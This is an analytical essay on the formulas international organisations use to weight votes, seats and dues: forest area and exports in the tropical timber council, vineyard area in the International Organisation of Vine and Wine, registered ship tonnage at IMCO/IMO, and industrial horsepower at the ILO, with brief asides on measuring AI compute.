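They did so with the help of ten absent producers, eight of them African, which had assigned their votes to Panama. Those ten had 192 votes in the 2025 table. With its own 13, Panama could on paper represent 205 votes, far more than Brazil. Without the African assignments, the producers would have been well short of 667 votes.

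Only one African member was up to date with its dues, so at least seven of those eight were in arrears. Members in arrears are not allowed to vote, so the quorum probably included votes that their holders could not have cast. The secretariat had a practical reason to count them, since the council might seldom reach a quorum if it excluded every member in arrears.

Some seats were empty for reasons other than arrears. African delegates reportedly had trouble getting visas, and travel difficulties delayed Benin's delegation until the fourth day. The United States, a consumer that helped to lead the preparations for a new agreement, also did not attend. Africa holds 288 votes on the 2025 table. If all its members stayed away, the absence of other producers with 46 votes would prevent an ordinary quorum. Under a formula that gave votes only to countries that attended or paid their dues, Africa's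 absence and its forests would both matter less to the council's business.

### Whether export votes reward logging

The environmental objection to export votes is that a country gains influence over tropical forests by cutting them down and selling the timber. The arithmetic partly supports this. A country gains three votes if its share of producers' net exports rises by one percentage point, but it would have to lose about 14 million hectares of forest to lose three forest votes, other things being equal. Logged forest usually still counts as forest, so a country can increase its exports for years before it loses any forest votes.

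But the objection is weak as a claim about incentives, for the same reason as in the coffee council. Three more votes would cost a government about $9,800 a year in dues and be of little use in a council that rarely counts votes.

The objection is stronger as a claim about who governs. Indonesia has about two-thirds of its votes because of exports, and a council that gives more weight to exporters might favour the timber trade when it sets priorities. ITTO's spending does not fit this well. By Satkuru's account, about 80% of the projects ITTO has funded concerned forest management, and the rest concerned industry, market access and processing. But donors, most of them consumers, choose which projects to pay for, so the spending may reflect their preferences more than the producers' votes.

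Defenders of the formula can also reply that the weights seldom matter, because Article 12 of the 2006 agreement requires the council to seek consensus and allows a vote only when consensus fails. In Panama the council adopted four decisions, including the budget and the work programme, and the published accounts of the session mention no ballot. The council did vote on the 2024 extension, but no member opposed it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history describes the long disputes over choosing an executive director, in 2007 and again from 2014 to 2016, as wrangling between regions, and mentions no vote that settled them. These records show no case in which the weights decided a contested question.

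Seeking consensus only partly removes the effect of the vote weights. During the search, Togo can hold up a proposal as easily as Brazil can, regardless of the formula. But delegates know what would happen if they failed to agree, so a country that could block a special vote can hold out, while one with 20 votes and no allies cannot. The minutes would not record this kind of influence, so the weights may still have an effect even though no ballot has been decisive. Without a decisive ballot, however, it is hard to argue that they have done much harm or much good.

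### Renegotiating votes and dues

Governments must now decide whether to keep the formula in the next agreement. In November 2024 Alexander Knapp, a consultant, advised the working group preparing for the talks to keep the focus on timber flows and to bring the value of standing forests into governance and decision-making. He cited research that puts the value of a standing forest's services, such as storing carbon and sheltering wildlife, at $2,000 per hectare a year.

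Valuing every hectare at $2,000 would leave the forest votes unchanged, because each country's share of the value would equal its share of the area. The votes would change only if the council valued some forests more highly than others, for example by giving dense rainforest more weight than dry savanna woodland. The council would then need to agree on the values, which are harder to negotiate than hectares. Knapp had tried out some voting models but, on Satkuru's advice, left them out of his report so that members could decide for themselves.

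Some members have asked whether votes need to be tied to dues. If they were separate, Brazil could keep its forest votes and pay according to its income, and a poor country with a large forest would not have to choose between influence and affordable dues. The argument for keeping the link is that it discourages governments from overstating their forests or exports, because they have to pay for the extra votes every year. This deterrent is weak for forests, at about $700 for each additional million hectares, and the pool weakens it further in Africa.

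The proposal to separate votes from dues has little momentum, though accounts differ on how the working group left the matter. When Canada raised it in Panama, Satkuru replied that the group had "not in fact fully endorsed" separation, according to the International Tropical Timber Council. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that she said the group had reached a consensus against it. Canada and Satkuru may also have been discussing slightly different ideas, as Canada had asked about separating membership status (producer or consumer) from both votes and dues.

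Satkuru attributed the resistance to most large members wanting their votes to reflect their size, whether measured by the forest they hold or the voluntary contributions they make. Forest holdings already count towards votes, but voluntary contributions do not. Japan pledged $715,408 during the session and was the only member to announce new money for projects there. In the same week, its votes fell from 113 to 102 because its share of timber imports had shrunk.

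The division into producers and consumers is also under discussion. The forest votes depend on this division, because only producers have them. The European Union questioned whether the two sides still have opposing interests, and the United Kingdom tentatively favoured a single or hybrid membership. Japan, Malaysia and, provisionally, Panama wanted to keep the present structure. Panama is classed as a producer but imports three times as much wood as it produces. About ten of its 13 votes are its equal share, and only about one comes from its forest.

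Merging producers and consumers into a single class of members would end the guarantee that neither side can outvote the other. Members would also have to decide how to weigh a hectare of forest against a cubic metre of imports, which the present treaty does not require. A producer's forest is now weighed only against other producers' forests and exports. In a common pool, Brazil's forest would be weighed against China's purchases, and the consumers, who pay 90% of their dues on time, might not accept a large transfer of votes to countries that pay a smaller share on time.

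The talks will also cover arrears. The European Union asked whether the council might write off old debts when the new agreement begins. That could bring African members back, but it could also persuade members who are thinking of paying to wait. The secretariat hopes the approach of negotiations will instead encourage them to settle.

The council next meets in Yokohama in the second week of November 2026, together with the first session of the committee that will prepare the negotiations. The provisional timetable then includes a second preparatory session in early 2027 and four rounds of talks under UNCTAD, ending in the first quarter of 2029. The current agreement expires in December 2029. The European Union's delegate doubted, with good reason, that this leaves enough time for ratification. Governments finished the current agreement in January 2006, but it did not take effect until December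 2011.

Under the International Tropical Timber Council's guidance to members, the council can extend the old treaty by another special vote if the new one is ready but not yet in force. Unless the arrears fall, about half of the producers would again be unable to vote on the extension, and their votes, including those for the forests of the Congo basin, would again go to the members that had paid their dues.

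## Vineyard area in the votes of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine

The International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV) has a single class of members, and its voting formula combines a stock, each country's vineyard area, with two flows, its wine production and consumption. The timber council, by contrast, does not have to weigh forests against imports.

The OIV is a scientific and technical body with no power over prices or supply. It recommends standards for winemaking, labelling and laboratory analysis, which governments may adopt. Eight countries, including France, Italy and Spain, founded its predecessor in 1924. Its present treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the International Organisation of Vine and Wine* (2001), took effect in 2004. Its 51 members have 90% of the world's vineyard area, 88% of its wine production and 75% of its wine consumption, according to the OIV's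 press release *State of the World Wine Sector* (2026). The United States, the fourth-largest wine producer, left in 2001.

### Basic and additional votes

Under the 1924 arrangement, a government had between one and five votes, depending on how much it chose to pay. Negotiators ended this in 2001, as Penne (2003) explained to the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*. Statistics now determine a country's additional votes, which in turn determine most of its dues.

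Each member has two basic votes. The treaty then creates half as many additional votes as there are basic votes and distributes them according to each country's position in the wine sector. With 51 members, that makes 102 basic votes and 51 additional ones, 153 in all. The equal part is therefore two-thirds of the total, against 40% of producers' votes in the timber council and 21% of exporters' votes in the coffee council. If the organisation divides the additional votes in exact proportion,

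votes = 2 + 51 × the country's coefficient

The coefficient is the country's percentage share of the sector. The treaty has no rounding rule, and it gives additional votes only to "certain member states", so the smallest wine countries may get none.

The organisation collects one-third of its dues on basic votes and two-thirds on additional votes. There are half as many additional votes as basic votes, so each additional vote costs four times as much. A country with only its two basic votes has 1.3% of the votes and pays 0.65% of the dues.

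The weighted votes decide only the budget, the dues, the choice of auditor and the election of the director general and the various presidents. These decisions need two-thirds of the weighted votes plus one, and elections also need the support of more than half the members taking part. Vineyard area does not count in scientific and technical resolutions, which members adopt by consensus or, if that fails, by a vote in which each member has one vote. A government can delay such a vote for a year by claiming that its essential national interests are at risk, and can stop it altogether if its foreign minister confirms the objection in writing.

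The treaty also lets a delegation represent only one other member, so no government could collect absent members' votes as Panama did in the timber council.

### The coefficient

Annex 1 of the treaty confirms the weights of 60, 20 and 20%:

coefficient (%) = 100 × (0.60 × P ÷ P of all members + 0.20 × S ÷ S of all members + 0.20 × C ÷ C of all members)

| Variable | What it measures | Averaging period |
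|---|---|---|
| P | Production of wine, special wines, musts (grape juice for winemaking) and spirits made from grapes or wine, all in wine equivalents | Latest five years with statistics, leaving out the two extreme values |
| S | Total vineyard area | Latest three years with statistics |
| C | Apparent consumption of wine and wine equivalents: production − exports + imports | Latest three years with statistics |

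The organisation updates the coefficients every three years and at the start of the budget year after a new member joins. Under the OIV's internal rules, the *Règlement intérieur* (2025), the director general tells members at the opening of every assembly how many votes each has.

"The two extreme values" most naturally means the best and the worst harvest. Harvests vary enough to justify leaving these out. French production, for example, fell from 47.2 million hectolitres (a hectolitre is 100 litres) in 2023 to 36.1 million in 2024. Vineyard area varies too little to need the same treatment, and in France it shrank by less than 2% over the same period.

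Consumption arguably does need it, because the treaty calculates consumption from production and trade and ignores changes in stored wine. If a country has a large harvest and stores the surplus, the formula counts that surplus as consumed.

Exports earn votes in the coffee and timber councils, but the consumption term in this formula subtracts them. A hectolitre that a country makes and drinks counts under both its P and its C. If the country exports that hectolitre, it counts under the exporter's P and the importer's C.

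### Spain, France, Italy and China

Spain has the largest vineyard area in the world, and Italy makes the most wine. China has a slightly larger vineyard area than Italy but makes about a twentieth as much wine. The estimates below use the 2021–2025 figures from OIV's *State of the World Wine Sector in 2025* (2026). The members' totals are the world totals multiplied by the members' shares of 88, 90 and 75%.

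| | Spain | France | Italy | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (million hectolitres) | 31.8 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 3.5 |
| Share of members' production | 14.9% | 18.8% | 21.7% | 1.6% |
| Vineyard area (thousand hectares) | 931 | 768 | 725 | 738 |
| Share of members' vineyard area | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Consumption (million hectolitres) | 9.7 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 5.7 |
| Share of members' consumption | 6.0% | 14.2% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
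| **Coefficient** | **13.1%** | **16.5%** | **17.9%** | **4.0%** |
| Additional votes | 6.7 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Total votes | 8.7 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Share of all votes | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Share of dues | 9.4% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 3.3% |

Spain's harvests from 2021 to 2025 were 35.5, 36.0, 28.4, 31.1 and 28.7 million hectolitres. Excluding the highest and lowest years, the average is 31.8 million, or 14.9% of the members' total. This share contributes 9.0 points to Spain's coefficient. Vineyard area adds 2.9 points and consumption adds 1.2.

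These are not the official coefficients. The published production figures exclude musts, which the treaty counts, and the published consumption figures allow for changes in storage, which the treaty does not. The storage difference can be large. In 2025 Italy's production minus its exports came to 23.4 million hectolitres before adding imports, but its published consumption was 20.2 million. The order of Italy and France could change with better data. Italy's lead over Spain is less likely to change, since Spain would need to raise its annual production by roughly 17 million hectolitres, more than half its present output, to close the gap.

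Spain hardly benefits from having its vineyard counted. Its share of vineyard area is almost the same as its share of production, so if production had a weight of 80% and area had none, Spain's coefficient would still be about 13%. Italy would gain roughly one vote and France about two-thirds of a vote, while China would lose about one. Counting area mainly moves votes from countries that produce a lot of wine per hectare to countries that produce little.

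The weights also determine how much the stock counts relative to the flows. On these figures, a hectare of vineyard counts as much as 11 hectolitres of wine produced, or 25 consumed. Italy makes about 61 hectolitres per hectare of vineyard, so its wine production counts for more than five times as much as its land. In China, which makes about three, the land counts for nearly four times as much as the wine produced. The negotiators chose only the three percentages. The rates follow from those percentages and the members' totals, and change as the totals change. The timber council could take the same approach if it created a single class of members, although its governments would still have to agree on the percentages.

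No single country comes close to a veto. Blocking a weighted decision takes about 51 of the 153 votes if every member takes part, and Italy, France and Spain together have 30. EU governments could block a decision by voting together. Twenty EU states are members, according to the European Commission (2025), and their basic votes plus the additional votes of the three largest come to about 64. Unlike in the coffee council, where the EU counts as one member, each of the twenty has its own two basic votes, and these add more to the bloc's total than the additional votes of Italy, France and Spain.

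### Vineyards that make no wine

The treaty refers to the "total surface area of the vineyard" and does not limit it to grapes for wine. In its statistics, the OIV defines vineyard area as all land planted with vines, whether for wine, table grapes or raisins, including vines too young to bear fruit. The secretariat probably uses the same figures for the votes, though the treaty does not specify this.

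On that reading, Türkiye gains the most relative to its wine industry. OIV's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists both Türkiye and China as member states. Türkiye has the world's sixth-largest vineyard, at 395,000 hectares, but it grows mainly table grapes and grapes for drying and makes less than a million hectolitres of wine. Its vineyard adds about 1.25 points to its coefficient, and its wine production adds less than 0.3. If the organisation allocates fractions of a vote, the vineyard gives Türkiye about 0.6 of a vote and costs it 0.8% of all members' dues, more than it pays for its two basic votes.

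Area is also a poor guide to output among countries that specialise in wine. Spain has more than eight times as much vineyard as South Africa but made less than three times as much wine in 2025. Drought and heat reduced the Spanish harvest that year, but even Spain's average harvest is only about three times South Africa's. To estimate how much wine a country could make, a council would also need to know the yield of its vines, their age and how many of them are for wine. The timber formula has a similar weakness.

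### A stock that owners can change

Growers planted every vineyard that the formula counts and can pull one up in a season, so a country's vineyard area reflects what they have recently expected to sell and, in some countries, what the government has subsidised. A country can also clear natural forest quickly but is slow to replace it, so a large forest today mostly reflects geography and past restraint.

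A country's vineyard area can change greatly within a decade or two. China's grew from 300,000 hectares in 2000 to 770,000 in 2015. Chile's has shrunk by 27% since 2019, and Brazil's grew by almost 10% in 2025. World vineyard area peaked at 10 million hectares in 1978, according to slides by Barker, Delgrosso and Costa (2024), in *OIV Conference*, and has since fallen to 7 million.

France lost about 34,000 hectares of vineyard in 2025, largely because growers were removing vines. Vinetur's *Global vineyard area shrinks for sixth straight year* reports that the French government has set aside €130 million to help pay for uprooting and reduce overproduction. In principle, the voting formula works against that policy, because France loses votes when growers remove surplus vines. The formula would also credit a country for new vines before they had produced any grapes.

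In practice, changes in vineyard area have very little effect on a country's votes and dues. One additional vote corresponds to about 630,000 hectares, more than the total vineyard area of any country except Spain, France, China and Italy. France will eventually lose about a twentieth of a vote because of the area it lost in 2025. Its dues will also fall slightly. On a budget of €1.5 million, which Penne gives as the predecessor's budget in 2003, France would save about €1,000 a year. Growers, who decide what to plant, do not cast the votes or pay the dues.

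The three-year update and three-year average slow the effect further. If growers pull up a vineyard just after an update, their country keeps the votes for it until the next update, and may keep some for longer if the new average includes years before the removal. This delay matters little for vineyards, since most national totals change by only a few per cent a year. If a stock doubled every year, the same rules would base members' votes on badly outdated figures.

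### Why area was included

Penne gives no reason for counting vineyard area, and neither does the explanatory memorandum in *Projet de loi 4944* (Polfer, 2002), which Luxembourg's foreign minister sent to parliament. In Penne's brief account of the drafting, a committee of about a dozen countries worked on proposals with the help of a consultancy's studies, sent recommendations to governments in 1999 and left the final text to a conference of members.

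The most likely reason for including vineyard area is to represent countries that grow grapes for uses other than wine. In 1958 the organisation's predecessor added "vine" to its name to attract producers of table grapes and raisins, and the 2001 treaty includes both products in the organisation's work. Production and consumption in the formula cover only wine, musts and spirits. Without the area term, a country that dried its whole grape harvest could earn additional votes only for its imports of those products. Negotiators may also have favoured area because it varies less than the harvest, but the five-year average already smooths out most of the variation in harvests.

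Neither document mentions a member objecting to the area term. The dispute Penne describes was between the United States and European members over winemaking practices and the protection of place names. The United States lost several votes before it left. Penne presents the new preference for consensus as a remedy for such conflicts. The weighted votes may have attracted little attention. In the memorandum, Polfer told Luxembourg's parliament that elections and the budget would be decided by one vote per member, although the treaty requires weighted votes for both.

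Members would be more likely to complain about their dues than their votes. A country with a large vineyard area that makes little wine pays dues on that area every year, but the organisation takes its technical decisions by consensus or with one vote per member.

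## Ship tonnage in the maritime organisation and the question of whose stock it is

Unlike a forest or a vineyard, a ship can quickly change countries. Its owner moves it from one country's register to another's, and it then flies the second country's flag and comes under that country's laws. A country can therefore have a huge registered fleet that belongs mostly to foreigners, while a country with many shipowners can have few ships under its own flag. In 1959 the members of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), disagreed over which of these was a "ship-owning" nation and asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion.

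### Eight of fourteen seats

IMCO's convention of March 1948 reserved seats for shipping countries on smaller bodies rather than weighting votes by tonnage. One of these bodies, the Maritime Safety Committee, dealt with matters such as ship construction, collision rules and dangerous cargoes. The Assembly of all members elected fourteen countries to the committee from those "having an important interest in maritime safety", and Article 28(a) required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The others represented the main regions and countries with different interests, such as supplying many seamen or carrying many passengers.

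The International Court of Justice, in *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), traced how negotiators arrived at these numbers. In July 1946 a drafting committee in London proposed twelve seats, nine of them for the largest ship-owning nations. India argued that these nations should have only seven of the twelve, because countries with few merchant ships also had an important interest in safety. Denmark wanted them to have nine out of fourteen. The compromise of eight out of fourteen gave them 57% of the seats, slightly less than the 58% India had proposed.

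The Court gave a practical reason for that majority. IMCO could only recommend rules, so it needed the cooperation of the governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships. Outside the committee, those governments would have had less reason to apply its recommendations.

### The election of January 1959

The Secretary-General gave the first Assembly a list of members ranked by registered tonnage, using the 1958 tables of *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. Gross tons measure a ship's size, not the weight it can carry.

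| Rank | Member | Registered fleet, 1958 (million gross tons) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 25.59 | Elected |
| 2 | United Kingdom | 20.29 | Elected |
| 3 | Liberia | 10.08 | 11 for, 14 against, 3 abstentions |
| 4 | Norway | 9.38 | Elected |
| 5 | Japan | 5.47 | Elected |
| 6 | Italy | 4.90 | Elected |
| 7 | Netherlands | 4.60 | Elected |
| 8 | Panama | 4.36 | 9 for, 14 against, 5 abstentions |
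| 9 | France | 4.34 | Elected |
| 10 | West Germany | 4.08 (includes East Germany) | Elected |

Nobody challenged the tonnage figures. Liberia wanted the Assembly to treat them as binding, but the Assembly adopted a British proposal to vote on each country separately. It then rejected Liberia and Panama and elected the next two countries on the list. Panama was ahead of France by only about 20,000 tons, less than the tonnage of three average Panamanian ships, so a few owners could have put France ahead by changing flags.

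Liberia and Panama were flag-of-convenience states, where foreign owners registered ships, often to reduce costs. Transport unions had boycotted such ships in December 1958, a month before the election. The British delegate said flags of convenience were outside the discussion, but he also said that the ships "had really to belong to the countries in question", and that those of Liberia and Panama obviously did not. He added that neither country could yet contribute much to maritime safety.

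In a written statement to the International Court of Justice, Liberia accused the "traditional" maritime nations, including Britain, Norway and France, of trying to eliminate competition from newer fleets. France took one of the two seats that the vote left open, which fits the accusation but does not prove it. The Court acknowledged that the case had a political side but addressed only the legal question.

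### What makes a ship a country's own

Liberia, Panama and the United States argued that only registered tonnage counted. By that measure, Liberia had 1,073 ships totalling 11.07 million tons at the end of 1958.

Norway suggested a calculation based on the nationality of the owners:

a country's fleet = ships under its flag − foreign-owned ships under its flag + its nationals' ships under other flags

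Liberia replied that it would also have qualified on ownership. It counted 514 ships, totalling 6.08 million tons, in the names of Liberian citizens or companies, and claimed fifth place on that basis. Counting companies weakens the claim, because a foreign shipowner could set up a company in Liberia and register a ship in its name. A test of beneficial ownership depends on who controls the ship and profits from it. Liberia's figure does not show how much of its fleet would have passed that test.

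Other governments argued that registering a ship was not enough to make it part of a country's fleet. They said there had to be a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag, citing Article 5 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, which was not yet in force. Britain and the Netherlands thought that the term "ship-owning nations" had no precise meaning and that the Assembly could judge the realities for itself.

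France also argued for a free choice because committee members were eligible for re-election, so a country with one of the largest fleets could presumably lose its seat. But the re-election rule would also make sense if a country kept its seat only while its fleet remained among the eight largest. France had a better argument from the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose assembly also elected its council from categories such as states of major importance in air transport. Most delegates there treated the categories as guidance, but the categories did not reserve a fixed number of seats for the largest states.

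### The opinion of 8 June 1960

By nine votes to five, the Court advised that the Assembly had not constituted the committee in accordance with the convention.

The majority first rejected the claim that the Assembly could choose freely. The phrase "shall be the largest ship-owning nations" was mandatory, and every draft since 1946 had referred to "the" largest. Negotiators had changed "selected" to "elected" only in the last days of drafting, without recorded discussion, so the majority did not accept that the new word gave the Assembly wider powers. If the Assembly could decide that a country with a huge fleet had no important interest in safety, the eight reserved seats would guarantee nothing. In the majority's view, having one of the eight largest fleets was itself an important interest in safety.

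They then had to choose between registered tonnage and beneficial ownership. The organisation's practice favoured registration. Its convention could take effect only once 21 states had joined, seven of them with at least a million gross tons each. To apply that test, United Nations officials had counted registered tonnage without asking who owned the ships. The Assembly had also elected Japan and Italy to the Council, another of IMCO's bodies, after a report that cited their registered tonnage. On 19 January 1959, four days after rejecting Liberia and Panama, it based members' dues mainly on registered tonnage, so Liberia would have to pay for tonnage that had not earned it a seat.

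Earlier safety treaties, such as the Load Line Convention of 1930, also treated a ship as belonging to the country that registered it. Lloyd's Register for 1948 listed registered fleets under the heading "Countries where owned". It is quite plausible, then, that the maritime experts who drafted Article 28(a) did not see registration and ownership as rival measures.

The majority also thought that the nationalities of shareholders and other beneficial owners would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure". In support, they quoted the British delegate, who had called shareholders' nationalities "an unnecessarily complicated criterion" in the Assembly. Once they had settled on registered tonnage, they considered the genuine link irrelevant.

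Two of the five dissenting judges published their reasons. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, read Article 28(a) as a two-stage test in which the Assembly first decided which members had an important interest in safety, then gave the eight seats to the largest ship-owning nations among them. He thought the majority had made the safety condition superfluous, and he took no position on what "ship-owning" meant.

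Each side therefore accused the other of leaving part of the article without effect. The majority's reading seems to have this problem less, because the safety condition still mattered for the other six seats. Klaestad's reading would work if the Assembly judged safety interests in good faith, but a hostile majority could disqualify a country with a large fleet before anyone compared tonnages. Klaestad replied, correctly, that a power can exist even if someone might abuse it, but this does not explain why the negotiators would have argued for two years over how many seats to guarantee.

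*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1960) attacked the choice of measure more directly. Moreno Quintana wrote that registering ships is different from owning a merchant fleet, which is "not an artificial creation" but serves the needs of a national economy. This is persuasive as economics, since a register can grow without any growth in the country's trade or shipping industry. But he proposed no way to measure the genuine link he thought necessary, and left the Assembly to judge it.

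The Maritime Safety Committee is now open to every IMO member, so filling its seats no longer requires ranking fleets. Registered tonnage still matters elsewhere in the organisation.

### Fleets and trade in today's rules

The Council, which supervises the organisation's work between Assemblies, has always had separate seats for shipping and trade. In 1948 it had 16 members, eight from countries that provided international shipping services and eight from countries with an interest in seaborne trade. It now has 40. Category (a) has ten seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, category (b) has ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and category (c) has 20 for states with special interests in maritime transport or navigation.

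Seaborne trade and shipping services are both strictly flows, but in 1959 the organisation used registered tonnage, a stock, as its measure for Japan and Italy. With separate seats, members also don't have to decide how much cargo should count as much as a ship, the kind of problem that the wine organisation had to settle with percentages. Members only have to agree on the number of seats in each category.

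The convention has no formula for ranking candidates. A country with a large register, such as Liberia, and a country with large shipowners, such as Greece, can both claim a major interest in providing shipping services. The Assembly elects the Council from these candidates, so it has roughly the freedom of choice that Britain claimed for it in 1959.

In December 2021 the Assembly adopted amendments to enlarge the Council to 52 members. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, categories (a) and (b) would have 12 seats each and category (c) 28. The share of seats for shipping and trade would fall from half to 46%. Members would serve four years instead of two, and the quorum would be 34 under IMO's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (2021).

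These amendments need acceptance by two-thirds of IMO's members, or 117 of the 175 it had at the time, regardless of their tonnage. According to IMO, the Assembly aimed for the amendments to take effect by 2025. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists only 35 acceptances by April 2026, with sixteen from 2023 and only four from 2025. Liberia, Panama, China and Japan are not on the list. In July 2026 i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* still described the amendments as not in force, and at the recent pace they will not be for many years.

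Members' dues still depend mainly on registered tonnage, with smaller parts for a basic fee and ability to pay. A country with an open register therefore owes more when foreign owners move ships to its flag, though it can recover the cost through registration fees.

Tonnage has its clearest legal effect in the rules for bringing IMO treaties into force. The million-ton threshold in the 1948 convention became easier to meet as fleets grew, and many later treaties use a share of the world fleet instead. The 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, for example, needed 25 states that together had at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Such a threshold protects states that join early, whose ships might otherwise bear the cost of new safety rules while competing with a much larger fleet that does not follow them.

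The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which took effect in June 2025, used both a stock and a flow in its conditions for entry into force. At least 15 states had to join, and their fleets had to make up at least 40% of the world's tonnage. Their combined yearly recycling volume, measured at its highest in the previous ten years, also had to equal at least 3% of their combined fleet tonnage. Without this recycling condition, the treaty could have taken effect without the countries where most ships are broken up.

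Thresholds based on registration give the largest flag states considerable influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. Their shares of gross tonnage are slightly different, but if all three stayed out of a treaty, states with about nine-tenths of the remaining fleet would have to join to meet a 50% threshold.

### Flags and owners in 2026

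None of the three largest flag states is among the three largest owners. The figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) are for the start of the year, when the world fleet had a carrying capacity by weight of 2.5 billion deadweight tons. The percentages are approximate.

| Rank | Flag | Million deadweight tons | Share | Country of owners | Million deadweight tons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
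| 1 | Liberia | 447 | 18% | Greece | 397 | 16% |
| 2 | Panama | 350 | 14% | China | 377 | 15% |
| 3 | Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% | Japan | 243 | 10% |

In January 2025 Greek shipowners controlled 5,124 ships, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag, according to To Vima. Nearly all of that fleet would count as Greece's under Norway's calculation, but only the ships on the Greek register would count under the Court's reading.

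The calculation would also be easier today. UNCTAD publishes annual figures on the beneficial ownership of ships of at least 1,000 gross tons. These make up a little over half of the world's 116,000 merchant ships and a far larger share of their tonnage. UNCTAD leaves out smaller ships because their true owners are not always known. The Court's practical objection to counting owners is therefore much weaker now, although governments would have more reason to dispute the figures if seats depended on them.

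Weighting votes by shipbuilding, which is a flow, would favour yet another group of countries. Shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the gross tonnage completed in 2025. A Korean-built ship can belong to a Greek company, fly the Liberian flag and carry cargo from Brazil to China. It is similarly hard to say whose stock an AI chip is when it operates in one country and belongs to a company in another.

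Which country a ship's tonnage should count towards depends on what the council needs its members to do. The flag state has the legal authority to inspect a ship and enforce safety rules on it, so the Court's measure suited a safety committee even if it was a poor guide to wealth or expertise. Ownership would be a better basis for a body meant to influence investment, because owners decide which ships to order. Seaborne trade would be better than either for representing countries that depend on shipping. A council that used one figure for all three purposes would give some of the countries it needed little influence.

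Registered tonnage can also change much faster than forest or vineyard area. Liberia's fleet more than doubled in the nine years after 1958, and NZPA-Reuter's *Liberia Leads The World* reported in 1967 that it had overtaken Britain's. The report called Liberia the "leading shipowning nation", although the figures it gave were for registered ships. More recently, ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* found that Liberia's fleet had grown by 6.1% while Panama's had shrunk by 3.9%. Such swings can happen when ships change flag, even if none are built or scrapped.

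Some ships fly flags that no country has granted them. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* describes ships with fraudulent registrations, some on registers that are themselves fraudulent. Such ships are legally stateless. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), IMO's Legal Committee has begun work on voluntary registration guidelines, partly to deal with this fraud. Until governments can reliably detect false registrations, a ranking based on the flags that ships claim could credit a country with ships it never agreed to register.

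## Installed machinery as a measure: industrial horsepower and nuclear reactors

Governments have measured states by their installed machinery in at least two cases, but they did not use the result to weight votes in either. The International Labour Organization (ILO) counted industrial horsepower, among other things, to decide which states got reserved seats on its executive. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997, uses reactor capacity to set how much each state pays after a nuclear accident. These two cases are still the nearest precedents for measuring installed compute, because horsepower and reactor capacity also describe what machines could do at full power, whether or not anyone is running them.

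### Eight seats for the industrial powers

The Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919 to set international labour standards. Article 393, reproduced in the US Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, gave governments 12 seats on the Governing Body. Eight went to the members "of the chief industrial importance", and the other governments elected the remaining four.

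Britain had wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the war. Belgium's delegate, Emile Vandervelde, objected that winning a war did not qualify a country for a permanent seat, and the British proposed industrial importance as the criterion instead. The treaty did not define industrial importance, so a committee in London had to quantify it.

Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, sets out the committee's seven criteria and their weights:

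| Criterion | Kind of measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers, including mining and transport | Total | 2 |
| Horsepower used in industry | Total | 2 |
| Merchant fleet | Total | 2 |
| Length of railways | Total | 1 |
| Industrial workers as a share of the population | Relative | 1 |
| Horsepower per head | Relative | 1 |
| Length of railways relative to the country's area | Relative | 1 |

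The leading state on each criterion scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the highest possible total was 1,000. Gretschaninow's *Die acht Staaten von größter wirtschaftlicher Bedeutung im Verwaltungsrat der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (1935) lists the same seven criteria and cites the League of Nations' *Official Journal* for 1922. The horsepower figures left out locomotives and ships, presumably because railways and fleets had their own criteria.

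The first list named the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland. The committee could not collect the data in time, so it hardly used its own criteria. Its British member admitted that it had chosen states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". When the United States stayed out of the organisation, the Governing Body temporarily gave the American seat to Denmark, which scored less than half as much as India on later figures.

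India protested in October 1919 and took its complaint to the League's Council in January 1920. It argued that the ILO should count the workers its rules would affect, including farm workers and artisans. The statisticians credited India with 8 million industrial workers, while the Indian delegation claimed 20 million.

India was also a British colony, and a member of the British cabinet appointed its delegation. An Indian seat would therefore have strengthened Britain's position on the Governing Body, which was one reason the American representative had opposed it in 1919.

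### Total horsepower and horsepower per head

Gidney reproduces the ILO's figures from the early 1920s, which include horsepower for 17 states but not the United States. The ranks below are calculated from those figures.

| State | Horsepower (millions) | Rank | Horsepower per head | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10.75 | 1 | 0.229 | 4 |
| Germany | 8.26 | 2 | 0.140 | 8 |
| France | 6.60 | 3 | 0.170 | 7 |
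| Japan | 3.35 | 4 | 0.059 | 13 |
| Canada | 2.30 | 6 | 0.261 | 2 |
| Belgium | 1.30 | 8 | 0.175 | 6 |
| India | 1.15 | 9 | 0.004 | 17 |
| Norway | 1.05 | 10 | 0.397 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 0.71 | 13 | 0.183 | 5 |

India and Norway had almost the same amount of machinery, but Norway had about 110 times as much per person. Switzerland had less machinery than India but earned 59 points for horsepower to India's 22, because it got 46 points from the per-person criterion alone.

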